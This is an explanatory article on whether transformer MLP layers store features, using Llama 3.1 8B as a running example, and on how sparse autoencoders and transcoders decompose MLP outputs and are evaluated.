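# Whether transformer MLP layers store features, and how MLP outputs are expanded to extract them

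## The transformer layer and what "stored in the MLP" can mean

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind current large language models. It receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token by passing the sequence through a stack of layers that all have the same structure. Each layer contains an attention block, which moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block, which processes each position separately. Many papers call the MLP block the feed-forward layer. The MLP blocks usually contain most of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

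Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study how neural networks compute their answers, often treat the MLP as the place where a model stores its facts and its features (the properties of the input that it represents). Many of them also train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to break the MLP's output into a list of features. "Stored" can mean that the MLP's weights hold a fact, that the activity of its neurons represents a property of the text, or that an outside method can recover that property from the MLP's output. Following a token through a layer helps show why these claims differ.

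### One token through one layer

Suppose the prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", and the model is Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 8B. For the last token, "of", the model looks up a vector of 4,096 numbers. This vector is the start of the *residual stream*, the running total that each position carries through all the layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Blocks pass information to each other only by reading from the stream and adding to it.

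Attention comes first. The layer makes a normalised copy of the stream by dividing the vector by the root mean square of its entries and rescaling each entry by a learned factor. This gives the attention block an input of standard size however large the running total has grown. Each of the layer's 32 attention heads then scores the current position against itself and every earlier one, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes a weighted average of vectors computed from those positions. If a head at "of" gives most of its weight to "Tower", it copies information about the tower to that position. An output matrix combines the heads' results into 4,096 numbers, which the layer adds to the stream.

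The MLP comes next. The layer normalises the updated stream and passes it to the MLP, which receives this one position and nothing else. Any information about the Eiffel Tower that reaches the MLP at "of" got there through attention, in this layer or an earlier one. The MLP returns 4,096 numbers, and the layer adds those too. With h for the stream before the layer:

h′ = h + Attention(Norm(h))

h″ = h′ + MLP(Norm(h′))

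Attention also takes in the earlier positions, which the notation leaves out. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the stream at any depth as the original token vector plus everything that the attention and MLP blocks have added so far. Because the stream is a sum, it makes sense to ask what one particular MLP contributes.

Inside the MLP, the original design has two matrices with a nonlinear function f between them (bias terms left out):

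MLP(x) = W_down · f(W_up · x)

W_up widens the input from d_model numbers (the width of the stream) to d_ff numbers, f acts on each one separately, and W_down narrows the result back to d_model. Each of the d_ff hidden values belongs to one *neuron*. In the original transformer, f is the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Without f, the two matrices would combine into a single linear map, and the extra width would have no benefit.

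Most current models use a gated version with a third matrix:

MLP(x) = W_down · (SiLU(W_gate · x) ⊙ (W_up · x))

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. SiLU(z) is z times the logistic function of z, so it leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes large negative ones towards zero. Each neuron now computes two quantities from the input and multiplies them, one acting as a gate on the other. *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (Shazeer, 2020) introduced this variant, called SwiGLU, and several related ones. With the number of weights held equal, SwiGLU lowered the log-perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of a text-infilling model from 1.677 to 1.636. Shazeer had no explanation for the gain. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) lists the PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen families among the models that use SwiGLU.

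In both versions, the hidden layer is wider than the residual stream. In Llama 3.1 8B, the hidden layer has 14,336 numbers, while the residual stream has 4,096 throughout the model. "What the MLP represents" can therefore refer to two different vectors. The *MLP activations* are the 14,336 hidden values just before W_down, and the *MLP output* is the 4,096 numbers just after it. Papers on "MLP features" can mean either, and the choice matters.

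### Where the weights are

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) lists the 8B model as having 32 layers, a width of 4,096, a hidden width of 14,336, and 32 attention heads that share 8 key/value heads. The configuration file on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face also specifies that each head has 128 dimensions and that the matrices have no bias terms. These figures are enough to calculate the number of weights in one layer.

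| Block | Matrices | Shape of each | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | W_gate, W_up, W_down | 4,096 by 14,336 (or the reverse) | 176.2 million |
| Attention | query and output | 4,096 by 4,096 | 33.6 million |
| Attention | key and value | 4,096 by 1,024 | 8.4 million |

The MLP has about 176 million weights, or 81% of the layer's total, and attention has about 42 million. Together, 32 such layers and the two vocabulary matrices have 8.03 billion weights, which matches the total *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) lists for the model.

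The better-known figure for the MLP's share of a layer's weights is two thirds, which comes from the classic design, where the hidden layer is four times as wide as the stream. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) counts 4d² weights per layer in attention and 8d² in the MLP, where d is the width of the stream. Llama's share is higher because its MLP has three matrices and a hidden layer 3.5 times as wide as the stream, which makes 10.5d² weights, and because its shared key/value heads cut attention to 2.5d².

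Mixture-of-experts models split each MLP into many smaller ones, called experts, and a small router selects a few of them for each token. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, has 128 experts per layer and runs 8 of them for each token, so it uses 3.4 billion of its 30.5 billion parameters at a time.

Facts have to be stored somewhere in the weights, and most of the weights are in the MLP. This makes the MLP a plausible place for the model's memory, but parameter counts alone don't establish that it is. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, provide a rough estimate of capacity. They trained models on invented biographies and found that, after about a thousand exposures to each fact, the models held around two bits of knowledge per parameter. At that rate, the MLP blocks of Llama 3.1 8B would have room for about 11 billion bits, and its attention blocks for fewer than 3 billion.

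But an MLP's capacity to store facts doesn't show what it actually stores. In the same experiments, models with no MLP layers also came close to two bits per parameter, so MLPs are not the only layers that can hold facts. MLP weights can also be redundant. *One Wide Feedforward is All You Need* (2023) removed the MLPs from the decoder of a translation model and made all the encoder layers share a single one, with only a modest loss of accuracy.

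*A Controlled Study of Attention-Only Transformers* (Ndubuaku, Mosoyan et al., 2026) directly tests whether a transformer needs MLPs. Removing the MLPs without changing the number of layers increased prediction loss by 0.47 nats. Replacing them with extra attention layers that had the same number of weights reduced the gap to about 0.006 nats, mostly from predictions where the context gives little help and the model has to rely on its weights. The models were small, with at most 87 million parameters. More importantly, the experiment shows where a network can store knowledge without MLPs. A model trained with MLPs may still store most of its knowledge in them, and the parameter count gives some reason to expect this, but testing it requires examining the trained MLPs themselves.

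### The output as a sum over neurons

One way to look is to rewrite the formula. Multiplying a matrix by a vector amounts to adding up the matrix's columns, each scaled by one entry of the vector. The MLP's output is therefore

MLP(x) = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ

where n is d_ff, aᵢ is the activation of neuron i, and vᵢ is the i-th column of W_down, the neuron's *value vector*. In the plain MLP the activation is aᵢ = f(kᵢ · x), where the *key vector* kᵢ is the i-th row of W_up. The key vector determines which inputs make the neuron fire, and the value vector is what the neuron then adds to the stream. (Attention blocks have "keys" and "values" of their own, which are different things.) Geva and colleagues illustrate the idea with a neuron whose key responds to text that describes a period of time and ends in "a", and whose value vector favours "while" as the next word.

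*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) uses the same sum for gated MLPs. Each neuron in a gated MLP has two input vectors, one from W_gate and one from W_up. Its activation is the SiLU of the input's dot product with the W_gate vector, multiplied by the input's dot product with the W_up vector. The second factor can be negative, so the neuron can either add its value vector to the residual stream or subtract it. Someone who looks only at the inputs with the highest positive activations will miss the inputs on which the neuron subtracts.

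The sum is exact and breaks the output into pieces without any extra training. But it follows from algebra alone and holds even for an MLP with random weights, so it is no evidence that the individual terms are meaningful. They are meaningful only if the neurons correspond to features.

### Features, neurons and superposition

A *feature* is a property of the input that the model represents, such as the text being in Korean or the current word being part of a web address. Most work in this area assumes that a feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, and that the further the activation vector extends along that direction, the more strongly the feature is present. Under Barez and colleagues' stricter definition, activity along the direction must both predict the concept and causally affect related behaviour.

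Neurons often respond to several unrelated things, although one neuron per feature would be the simplest arrangement. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such a neuron is called *polysemantic*, and a neuron that responds to only one thing is called *monosemantic*.

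It makes sense to hope for monosemantic neurons only in parts of the network that have a *privileged basis*, a set of axes that the network could not have replaced with a rotated set. A hidden layer with a ReLU has one, because the ReLU acts along the neuron axes. For example, if two neurons have the values (1, −1) before the ReLU, the ReLU turns them into (1, 0). Rotating the vector by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back then gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0).

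The residual stream has no privileged basis. Elhage and colleagues point out in their 2021 framework that one could rotate the whole stream, rotate every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, and get a model that behaves identically. This still holds with normalisation, at least in Llama's version, because the root mean square depends only on the vector's length and the learned rescaling can be folded into the matrix that follows. The MLP output is added directly to the stream, so its 4,096 coordinates are as arbitrary as the stream's. The MLP's activations do have a privileged basis, so it makes sense to ask what neuron 512 responds to, but it mostly doesn't make sense to ask this about coordinate 512 of the output.

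A privileged basis makes it possible for features to line up with neurons but doesn't guarantee it. The leading explanation for why they often don't is *superposition*, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are nearly at right angles to each other. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that this happens in small networks trained to compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct the list. Given five features, a network with two dimensions kept only the two most important when several features were usually present at once, but kept more than two when each feature was rarely present.

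A small example shows why it matters that features are rare. Five feature directions are spaced evenly around a circle, 72 degrees apart, and each feature is read by projecting the activation vector onto its direction. If only feature 1 is present, with strength 1, it reads 1, its two neighbours read 0.31 and the other two read −0.81. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading and applying a ReLU leaves only feature 1, at 0.69. If features 1 and 3 are both present with strength 1, each reads 0.19, while feature 2, which lies between them and is absent, reads 0.62. The same subtraction and ReLU then leave only feature 2 and remove both features that are present. Superposition causes little error overall as long as such collisions are rare. Spaces with thousands of dimensions can hold many more directions that are almost at right angles, so each collision causes less error.

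Llama's dimensions make some crowding in the residual stream plausible. Halfway through the model, 16 layers with 14,336 neurons each have added their value vectors to a stream with 4,096 dimensions, or 56 neurons per dimension. But Barez and colleagues are right to call superposition in large language models a hypothesis. Polysemantic neurons, its most visible symptom, can have another cause, as Bricken and colleagues show with a model that has a single on/off neuron. In their example, four equally common features never occur together, and each determines a different next token. If the neuron fires only for feature A, the model predicts A's token perfectly and otherwise splits its probability equally among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69.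 Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, even though the features are never active together and so can't interfere with each other.

### Three senses of "stored"

An MLP's weights can hold a fact, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. This fact is a link between features rather than a feature itself, because the tower and a question about location together make "Paris" more likely. The weights hold the fact if they supply that link, and they hold it even while the model is processing a recipe. The relevant evidence comes from changing weights or controlling how they were learned. It counts in favour if a researcher can edit a few MLP weights so that the model places the tower in Rome, under many different wordings and without disturbing other facts. Researchers can also train a model on invented facts and then find which weights the answers depend on. Deleting an MLP and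 seeing the answer disappear is weaker evidence, because the MLP may have been doing something else that the answer needed, such as working out that "Eiffel" and "Tower" belong together.

The claim that a feature is **represented in the activations** is about what happens while the model reads a particular text. If a pattern of MLP activations appears for Korean text and not otherwise, and if changing the pattern changes how the model continues, then the activations represent the language of the text. Both conditions need testing on new text, since a pattern can track a property the model doesn't use. Even good evidence of this kind doesn't show where the information came from. If the model reads a story in which the Eiffel Tower stands in Rome, attention can carry "Rome" to a later position where MLP neurons respond to it, so the activations represent information that was never in the model's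 weights.

A feature can be stored in the MLP in the sense that it is **recoverable from the output**. This sense is the relevant one for a sparse autoencoder on the MLP output, and it is the strictest because W_down discards information. W_down turns 14,336 numbers into 4,096, so the activations can change in at least 10,240 independent directions without changing the output. Suppose one neuron fires for the Eiffel Tower and another for the Louvre, and both have the same value vector, which promotes "Paris". The output is the same in either case. This loss is harmless for predicting what the rest of the model will do, since later layers also receive only the output. But it can hide the distinction a researcher is looking for when studying what the MLP computed.

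The output can also contain features that did not originate in the MLP. Elhage and colleagues noticed neurons whose input and output weights point in nearly opposite directions, and suggested that these neurons clear information from the residual stream. When such a neuron fires, the output contains the negative of a feature that an earlier block wrote. A method that decomposes the output may correctly list that feature, but a reader may then wrongly conclude that the MLP stores it.

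Accurate reconstruction is therefore only part of the evidence for this last sense. A decomposition can reconstruct the output accurately from units that the model does not use, and Barez and colleagues note that methods of this kind can find interpretable features even where there is no superposition. More informative tests compare the recovered units with the neurons whose value vectors went into the sum, or use a network whose features the experimenter knows in advance.

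## How a sparse autoencoder expands the MLP output

The MLP output of Llama 3.1 8B is a sum of 14,336 terms, one per neuron, and almost none of them are exactly zero. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) approximates this output with a much shorter sum. It is a separate network with one hidden layer, which researchers train after the language model is finished. Many papers call its hidden units "features", but *latents* is safer because a hidden unit may not match a feature of the language model.

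### Training on MLP outputs

Researchers first run the language model on ordinary text and save the vector that the MLP adds to the residual stream at each token. For *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) did this at every layer of two of Google's Gemma 2 models. They used sequences of 1,024 tokens, left out the special tokens that mark the start and end of a text, and trained each SAE on 4 to 16 billion tokens. For the 9-billion-parameter model, storing the vectors for 8 billion tokens from one site in one layer took about 100 tebibytes of disk. Vectors from the same document tend to resemble each other, so the training code shuffles them.

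The next step is to rescale the vectors. Their typical length can differ between layers by orders of magnitude, so a sparsity penalty that suits one layer could be far too strong or too weak for another. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu et al., 2024) trained SAEs on every layer of Llama 3.1 8B and scaled the vectors to an average length of √4096, or 64. It multiplied every vector at a site by the same constant, whereas the model's own normalisation rescales each token's vector separately, so a token with an unusually long output still has one afterwards. After training, it folded the constant into the SAE's weights.

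The SAE then encodes each output y into M latent activations and decodes them back into an approximation ŷ:

f = σ(W_enc(y − b_dec) + b_enc)

ŷ = W_dec f + b_dec

Row i of W_enc determines when latent i fires, and column i of W_dec is the direction dᵢ that it contributes. The function σ sets most activations to zero. The reconstruction is therefore b_dec + f₁d₁ + … + f_M d_M, which has the same form as the sum over neurons but far fewer active terms. Training adjusts the weights to minimise

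Loss = ‖y − ŷ‖² + λ · S(f)

where S measures how active the latents are and λ sets how much sparsity matters relative to accuracy. The language model stays frozen throughout. Nobody specifies in advance which features to look for, and researchers work out what a latent responds to afterwards, from the texts on which it fires.

Without a sparsity constraint, an SAE could reconstruct every output perfectly with 8,192 latents by giving each of the 4,096 coordinates one latent for its positive values and another for its negative values. This would reveal nothing, because the coordinates of the MLP output are arbitrary.

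### Three ways to enforce sparsity

| Method | Rule for a latent's value z | Sparsity term S |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Keep z if it is positive | Sum of the activations |
| TopK | Keep z if it is among the k largest | None |
| JumpReLU | Keep z if it exceeds the latent's own threshold θ | Number of active latents |

The number of active latents is hard to minimise directly, because training works by small adjustments and a small adjustment usually leaves that number unchanged. The L1 method, which Bricken and colleagues used in 2023, instead penalises the sum of the activations, which does respond to small adjustments.

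The drawback is that L1 also penalises latents that should be strongly active. Suppose a single latent with a unit-length direction should have activation a. Its learned activation f minimises (a − f)² + λf, which gives f = a − λ/2, so with a = 2 and λ = 0.4 the activation is 1.8. L1 training must also control the length of the decoder columns. Otherwise the SAE could halve every activation and double the length of every decoder column, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) prevents this by multiplying each activation in the penalty by the length of its column.

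TopK avoids both problems by dropping the penalty. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, 2024) keep the k largest latent values for each token and train on reconstruction error alone. This fixes the number of active latents directly, with no λ to tune. But every token gets the same number, whether it is a comma or the last word of a complicated sentence.

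JumpReLU lets the number of active latents vary between tokens. If three latents have values of 3.0, 1.2 and 0.3 and every threshold is 0.5, the first two stay active. If their values for the next token are 3.0, 0.4 and 0.3, only the first stays active, whereas TopK with k = 2 would keep two latents both times. JumpReLU goes back to penalising the number of active latents, so training has to rely on an approximate gradient. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) uses a version that penalises having more or fewer active latents than a target number.

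The methods can also be combined. He et al. train with TopK, then replace it with a fixed threshold chosen so that k latents are active on average. A latent is then no longer set to zero just because others are stronger.

### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose the MLP output has only two dimensions, and the model uses three features whose unit-length directions d₁, d₂ and d₃ are 120 degrees apart. The dot product of any two directions is −½, and the three directions add up to zero. The SAE has three latents and uses a ReLU with no biases. Its decoder columns and encoder rows are both d₁, d₂ and d₃. Gao and colleagues, among others, also start training with the encoder copied from the decoder.

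If the output is 2d₁, the encoder computes 2, −1 and −1. The ReLU turns these into 2, 0 and 0, and the decoder returns 2d₁ exactly.

If the output is d₁ + d₂, the first latent gets 1 from its own feature and −½ from the other, which makes ½. The second latent also gets ½, and the third gets −1, which the ReLU sets to 0. The decoder returns ½d₁ + ½d₂. The right latents fire, but the reconstruction is half the correct size. This effect of one feature on the reading of another is called *interference*.

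Doubling the encoder weights would correct the reconstruction of the pair, but 2d₁ would then be reconstructed as 4d₁. No encoder of this form reconstructs every case correctly. To read feature 1 correctly at any strength, alone or alongside either of the others, the first latent would need an encoder vector w with w·d₁ = 1, w·d₂ = 0 and w·d₃ = 0. These products add up to 1, but they must add up to 0 because d₁ + d₂ + d₃ = 0.

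As with the five directions on a circle, how much this matters depends on how often features occur together. If each feature is independently present on 1% of tokens, about 1% of the tokens with any feature have more than one, compared with about a third if each is present on 30% of tokens.

The sparsity penalty also determines which description of an output the SAE is trained to use. Since the three directions add up to zero, 2d₁ is the same vector as 3d₁ + d₂ + d₃. Both descriptions have the same reconstruction error, but the first has one active latent and an L1 penalty of 2λ, while the second has three and a penalty of 5λ. With 32,768 latents and 4,096 dimensions, every output has infinitely many exact descriptions, and only the sparsity penalty favors some over others.

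The sparsest exact description of d₁ + d₂ with no negative activations is the correct one, with both latents at 1. A slower search could find it, but the one-step encoder does not. Bricken and colleagues considered such searches and chose the simple encoder, partly because it can handle billions of examples. They were also concerned that a stronger method might recover features that the model can't access. An MLP applies one matrix and a nonlinearity to the residual stream, much as an SAE's encoder does to its input, so it faces similar interference.

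### Two different expansions

The MLP and the SAE both widen a vector and narrow it again. In Llama 3.1 8B, with an SAE on the MLP output, the sequence of widths is

4,096 → 14,336 → 4,096 → 32,768 → 4,096

The model learned the first expansion to predict text, while the SAE learned the second to reconstruct the MLP's output sparsely. The SAE's *expansion factor* is the number of latents divided by the width of the vector it decomposes, so here it is 8. He et al. trained SAEs of this size and others with 131,072 latents, an expansion factor of 32.

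The SAE widens the MLP output after W_down has narrowed it, but this doesn't undo W_down, because the SAE never receives the neurons' activations and many different activation patterns produce the same output. The neurons' value vectors could in principle serve as decoder columns, but almost every neuron in a gated MLP is at least slightly active on every token, and some have negative activations. Sparse training is unlikely to produce such a dictionary because it would need thousands of active latents.

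With an expansion factor of 8, Llama has only 2.3 latents per MLP neuron, which isn't many if the neurons are polysemantic and each takes part in several features. Bricken and colleagues decomposed the neurons' activations instead of the MLP output, so their expansion factors are relative to the number of neurons. By that measure, Llama's 32,768 latents would be a 2.3-fold expansion.

The SAE is larger than the MLP it describes, and its dictionary as a whole is no simpler. Its two matrices have about 268 million weights, compared with 176 million in the MLP. One such SAE for each of the 32 layers would take 8.6 billion weights, more than the entire language model. The SAE does simplify the description of a single token. With about 50 active latents, a reader has 50 directions and their strengths to interpret instead of 14,336 neurons.

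### Dead latents and feature splitting

Some latents "die" during training, meaning they stop firing. With a ReLU, a latent that is below zero on every input has no effect on the loss, so it gets no gradient that could revive it. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents could die without preventive measures. Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, of which 2%, 35% and 65% were dead. The largest SAE had only about 12 million working latents, so the expansion factor can greatly overstate how many latents are usable.

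Bricken and colleagues periodically reset dead latents to match examples that the SAE reconstructs badly. Gao and colleagues instead add a second loss term, which trains dead latents to predict the live latents' reconstruction error. This term and starting the encoder as a copy of the decoder together reduced the share of dead latents to 7% in an SAE with 16 million latents. Dead latents can still be a problem when very few latents are active. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which tests SAEs on synthetic data, found more dead latents when an average of 15 were active per token, even with the extra loss term. Many of these dead latents fired occasionally, but too rarely to count as alive.

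Published shares of dead latents are hard to compare because papers use different cut-offs. Gao and colleagues call a latent dead if it hasn't fired in 10 million tokens, while He and colleagues call it inactive if it hasn't fired in 100,000. A latent for a concept that appears once in a million tokens would usually count as inactive under the second cut-off but not as dead under the first.

Making the dictionary larger can also split one latent into several more specific ones, which is called *feature splitting*. In a dictionary of 512 latents, Bricken and colleagues found one for base64 text (a way of writing binary data as letters and digits). With 4,096 latents there were three: one mostly for letters, one mostly for digits, and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text. With 16,384 there were many more. In Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues saw a "San Francisco" latent become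 two and then eleven as the dictionary grew.

Bricken and colleagues suggest that the model has many fine-grained features packed closely together, and that a small dictionary has to merge them. But the sparsity penalty can also create specific latents that the model has no separate feature for. Suppose a model represents "red" and "square" as two directions at right angles, each with strength 1. Two separate latents reconstruct a red square with a total activation of 2, while a single "red square" latent pointing halfway between the two directions needs an activation of only √2, or about 1.41. If red squares are common enough, training will favour the dedicated latent even though the model only combined two simpler features. Lieberum and colleagues consider this plausible for wide SAEs.

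Both could be happening, and larger dictionaries also find features that smaller ones miss. In a 32-fold SAE on Llama's residual stream, He and colleagues found a latent specific to Brexit, while the closest match in the 8-fold version was a general latent for historical movements. In either case, the number of latents is not a count of the model's features.

A missing latent doesn't prove that a feature is absent, either. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them in their largest SAE. They estimate that an SAE would need around a billion live latents to include one for a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens.

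### Transcoders

Even a perfect SAE on the MLP output would leave open how the MLP produced that output, because the SAE never receives the MLP's input. A *transcoder* does. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, define it as

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec

Loss = ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ(z₁ + … + z_M)

where x is the vector that the MLP reads. The formulas for an SAE are almost the same, but the transcoder has to predict the output from the input instead of copying it through a bottleneck. In effect, it is a wider MLP with few active neurons, trained to imitate the original. Transcoders can be very wide: those in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) have 163,840 latents per layer.

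A transcoder's task is harder than an SAE's. As *Sparse Transformer* (2026) explains, an SAE only has to find a sparse code for a given vector. A transcoder must learn which inputs activate each latent and what that latent then writes, which correspond to a neuron's key and value vectors. Its encoder and decoder therefore work in different spaces, so He et al. don't initialize one as a copy of the other.

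An SAE on the MLP output can't separate neurons that share a value vector, such as the Eiffel Tower and Louvre neurons described earlier, but a transcoder can, because it reads the MLP input, which differs between the two landmarks. It may still not separate them, since a single latent that responds to both landmarks might reconstruct the output equally well.

A transcoder's encoder vectors can also be compared directly with anything that earlier parts of the model write to the residual stream. Dunefsky and colleagues multiplied one latent's encoder vector by the embedding of every token in GPT-2 small's vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens were fragments such as "owsky", "zyk" and "kowski", which suggests that the latent responds to Polish and similar surnames. This analysis used only the weights and did not require running the model on any text. However, a transcoder only imitates the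 MLP, and can match its outputs on ordinary text while computing them differently.

Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, add a direct linear path from input to output, which makes a *skip transcoder*:

TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec + W_skip x

W_skip helps because part of what an MLP does may be roughly linear and involve many dimensions at once. While a given set of 50 latents is active, an ordinary transcoder can respond to changes in its input along at most 50 independent directions, so imitating a linear map over thousands of dimensions would take far more latents. W_skip can do this as a single matrix, which for Llama would have about 17 million weights.

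The latents of a skip transcoder therefore only have to reconstruct the part of the MLP output that the linear path misses. This lowers the error, but the latents no longer cover everything the MLP does. A feature that the MLP passes on linearly, perhaps rotated into a new direction, may have no latent. W_skip is dense and nobody has labelled its parts. Paulo and colleagues leave its interpretation to future work.

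### Measuring the result

Three numbers appear in almost every paper on SAEs and transcoders.

**L0** is the average number of latents with a nonzero activation per token. A lower L0 means fewer latents to interpret, but it doesn't show whether they are meaningful. An L0 of 50 could include 20 latents that activate on every token, which gives little information about any particular token. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE could assign a separate latent to every possible vector. This lookup table would have an L0 of 1 and no reconstruction error, but it would provide no insight.

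**FVU**, the fraction of variance unexplained, is the average squared error of the reconstruction divided by that of always guessing the mean output. An FVU of 0% means the reconstruction is perfect, and 100% means it is no better than guessing the mean. In the two-dimensional example, with every feature at strength 1, the FVU is 0.25% if each feature is present on 1% of tokens and 7.5% if each is present on 30%.

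In the same example, the SAE can fail without raising FVU. If all three features are present at once, they cancel out and the output is zero. The SAE returns zero too, so the error is zero even though it has missed all three features. FVU also weights every direction equally, whether or not later layers use it, and a feature that appears once in a million tokens hardly affects the average.

Definitions of "explained variance" also vary. He et al. divide the error by the vector's squared length without first subtracting the mean. If the mean accounts for half of the average squared length, an SAE that always returned the mean would score about 50% on their measure but have an FVU of 1.

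**Delta loss** is how much the language model's prediction loss rises when the reconstruction replaces the real MLP output. Lieberum and colleagues measure it on about 2 million tokens. Unlike FVU, delta loss gives more weight to the errors that matter for prediction. But a single MLP usually adds only a small part of the residual stream, so even a poor reconstruction of its output may barely affect the loss. A low delta loss for an MLP output is therefore weaker evidence of a good reconstruction than the same figure for the whole stream.

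Some papers convert delta loss into a percentage, with 0% for replacing the activations with zeros and 100% for leaving the model unchanged. This percentage can make an SAE look better than it is, because zeroing an important vector raises the loss enormously. Gao and colleagues' largest SAE, on the residual stream of GPT-4, scored 98.2%, but with its reconstruction inserted, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% as much compute.

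None of the three numbers measures whether people can understand the latents, so researchers usually add a test with a second language model. Paulo and colleagues show a model 40 passages on which a latent fires and ask it to explain the latent. A scoring model then uses the explanation to judge which of 100 other passages, half of which activate the latent, do so.

Such scores can be high even when an explanation is too broad. Gao and colleagues describe a latent that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "fires on the word 'stop'" scored high under an earlier method because it covered every case where the latent fired, and the method gave little weight to the many cases where it didn't. Gao and colleagues expect this problem to get worse as dictionaries grow and latents become more specific.

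## Choosing where to attach the autoencoder

A researcher can attach an SAE to several vectors in the same layer: the MLP's activations, the MLP's output, the residual stream after the layer has added that output, or the vector from the attention heads. An SAE can only find features present in the vector it reconstructs, so the choice of site limits what it can reveal about the MLP. The choice also affects the computing resources the SAE needs, as these figures for an SAE with 32,768 latents on one layer of Llama 3.1 8B show.

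| Site | Width | Weights in the SAE | Contents of the vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP activations | 14,336 | 940 million | One MLP's hidden values, before W_down |
| MLP output | 4,096 | 268 million | What one MLP adds to the stream |
| Residual stream | 4,096 | 268 million | The token vector plus everything added so far |
| Attention heads | 4,096 | 268 million | The heads' results, before the output matrix |

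### The argument for the MLP output

An MLP affects the rest of the model only through the vector it adds to the residual stream. Someone who fully understood that vector on every input would know everything the MLP does for the model, even if they couldn't explain the activations of any individual neuron.

W_down discards at least 10,240 of Llama's 14,336 MLP dimensions (71%), so these can't influence any prediction. An SAE on the activations still has to reconstruct them, because its loss counts errors in every direction equally, while an SAE on the output never receives them. The practical effect is unclear, because 71% is a share of the dimensions and the neurons' activity may be concentrated in the directions that W_down keeps.

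Activation sizes also misrepresent how much each neuron contributes to the output. Suppose neuron A has an activation of 10 and a value vector of length 0.1, while neuron B has an activation of 1 and a value vector of length 2. A then adds a vector of length 1 to the stream, and B adds one of length 2. For an SAE on the activations, leaving out A adds 100 to the squared error and leaving out B adds only 1, so training will prioritise reconstructing A. For an SAE on the output, leaving out A adds 1 and leaving out B adds 4.

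The size of an activation is partly arbitrary. Multiplying a neuron's W_up vector by 10 and dividing its value vector by 10 leaves the MLP's output unchanged, but makes the neuron count 100 times as much in the loss of an SAE on the activations.

The other main advantage of the MLP output is that it isolates one block. After 16 layers of Llama, the residual stream is the sum of 33 vectors: the original token vector, 16 attention outputs and 16 MLP outputs, so a latent in the stream could come from one or more of them. A latent in an MLP's output describes something that MLP wrote, although it may be the negative of a feature that came from elsewhere, as with the neurons that clear information from the stream.

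Thinking about outputs can also make some odd-looking latents easier to understand. Bricken and colleagues found many latents that respond to one common word in one kind of text, such as "the" in mathematical writing. This category makes more sense as a description of the MLP's output, which raises the probability of words like "denominator" and "latter", than as something detected in the input. The same latent also fires on adjectives such as "special" when a mathematical noun phrase is likely to follow, as one would expect if the output defines the category.

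All of this supports attaching the autoencoder to the MLP output if the aim is to describe the MLP's effect on the rest of the model, rather than how the MLP produces that effect.

### The argument for the activations

An SAE on the activations can be translated into a description of the output, but the reverse isn't possible. If latent i has decoder column dᵢ in activation space, then W_down dᵢ is the direction it writes to the residual stream. A researcher can calculate this vector for every latent and set aside any latent for which it is close to zero. An output latent is compatible with infinitely many patterns of neuron activity, so it can't be traced back to particular neurons without further work.

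Features may also be easier to separate before W_down. Each neuron has its own axis in activation space, so any two neurons are at right angles. Their value vectors can be at any angle, and with 3.5 neurons for every output dimension, many must overlap. Two features that use different neurons can therefore interfere in the output even if they didn't in the activations.

Bricken and colleagues chose the MLP activations because they were the part of a one-layer transformer that still needed decomposing. Earlier work had analysed one-layer transformers without MLPs by multiplying their matrices together, which avoids having to interpret any hidden values. The ReLU in an MLP prevents this, so a one-layer transformer with an MLP was about the simplest language model that nobody could analyse.

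Their model had a residual stream of 128 dimensions and an MLP with 512 neurons, and they trained it on 100 billion tokens. They then trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents, or 1 to 256 times the number of neurons, on about 8 billion activation vectors. Most of their analysis concerns an SAE with 4,096 latents, of which 168 never fired in a sample of 100 million tokens and another 292 fired on fewer than one token in a million.

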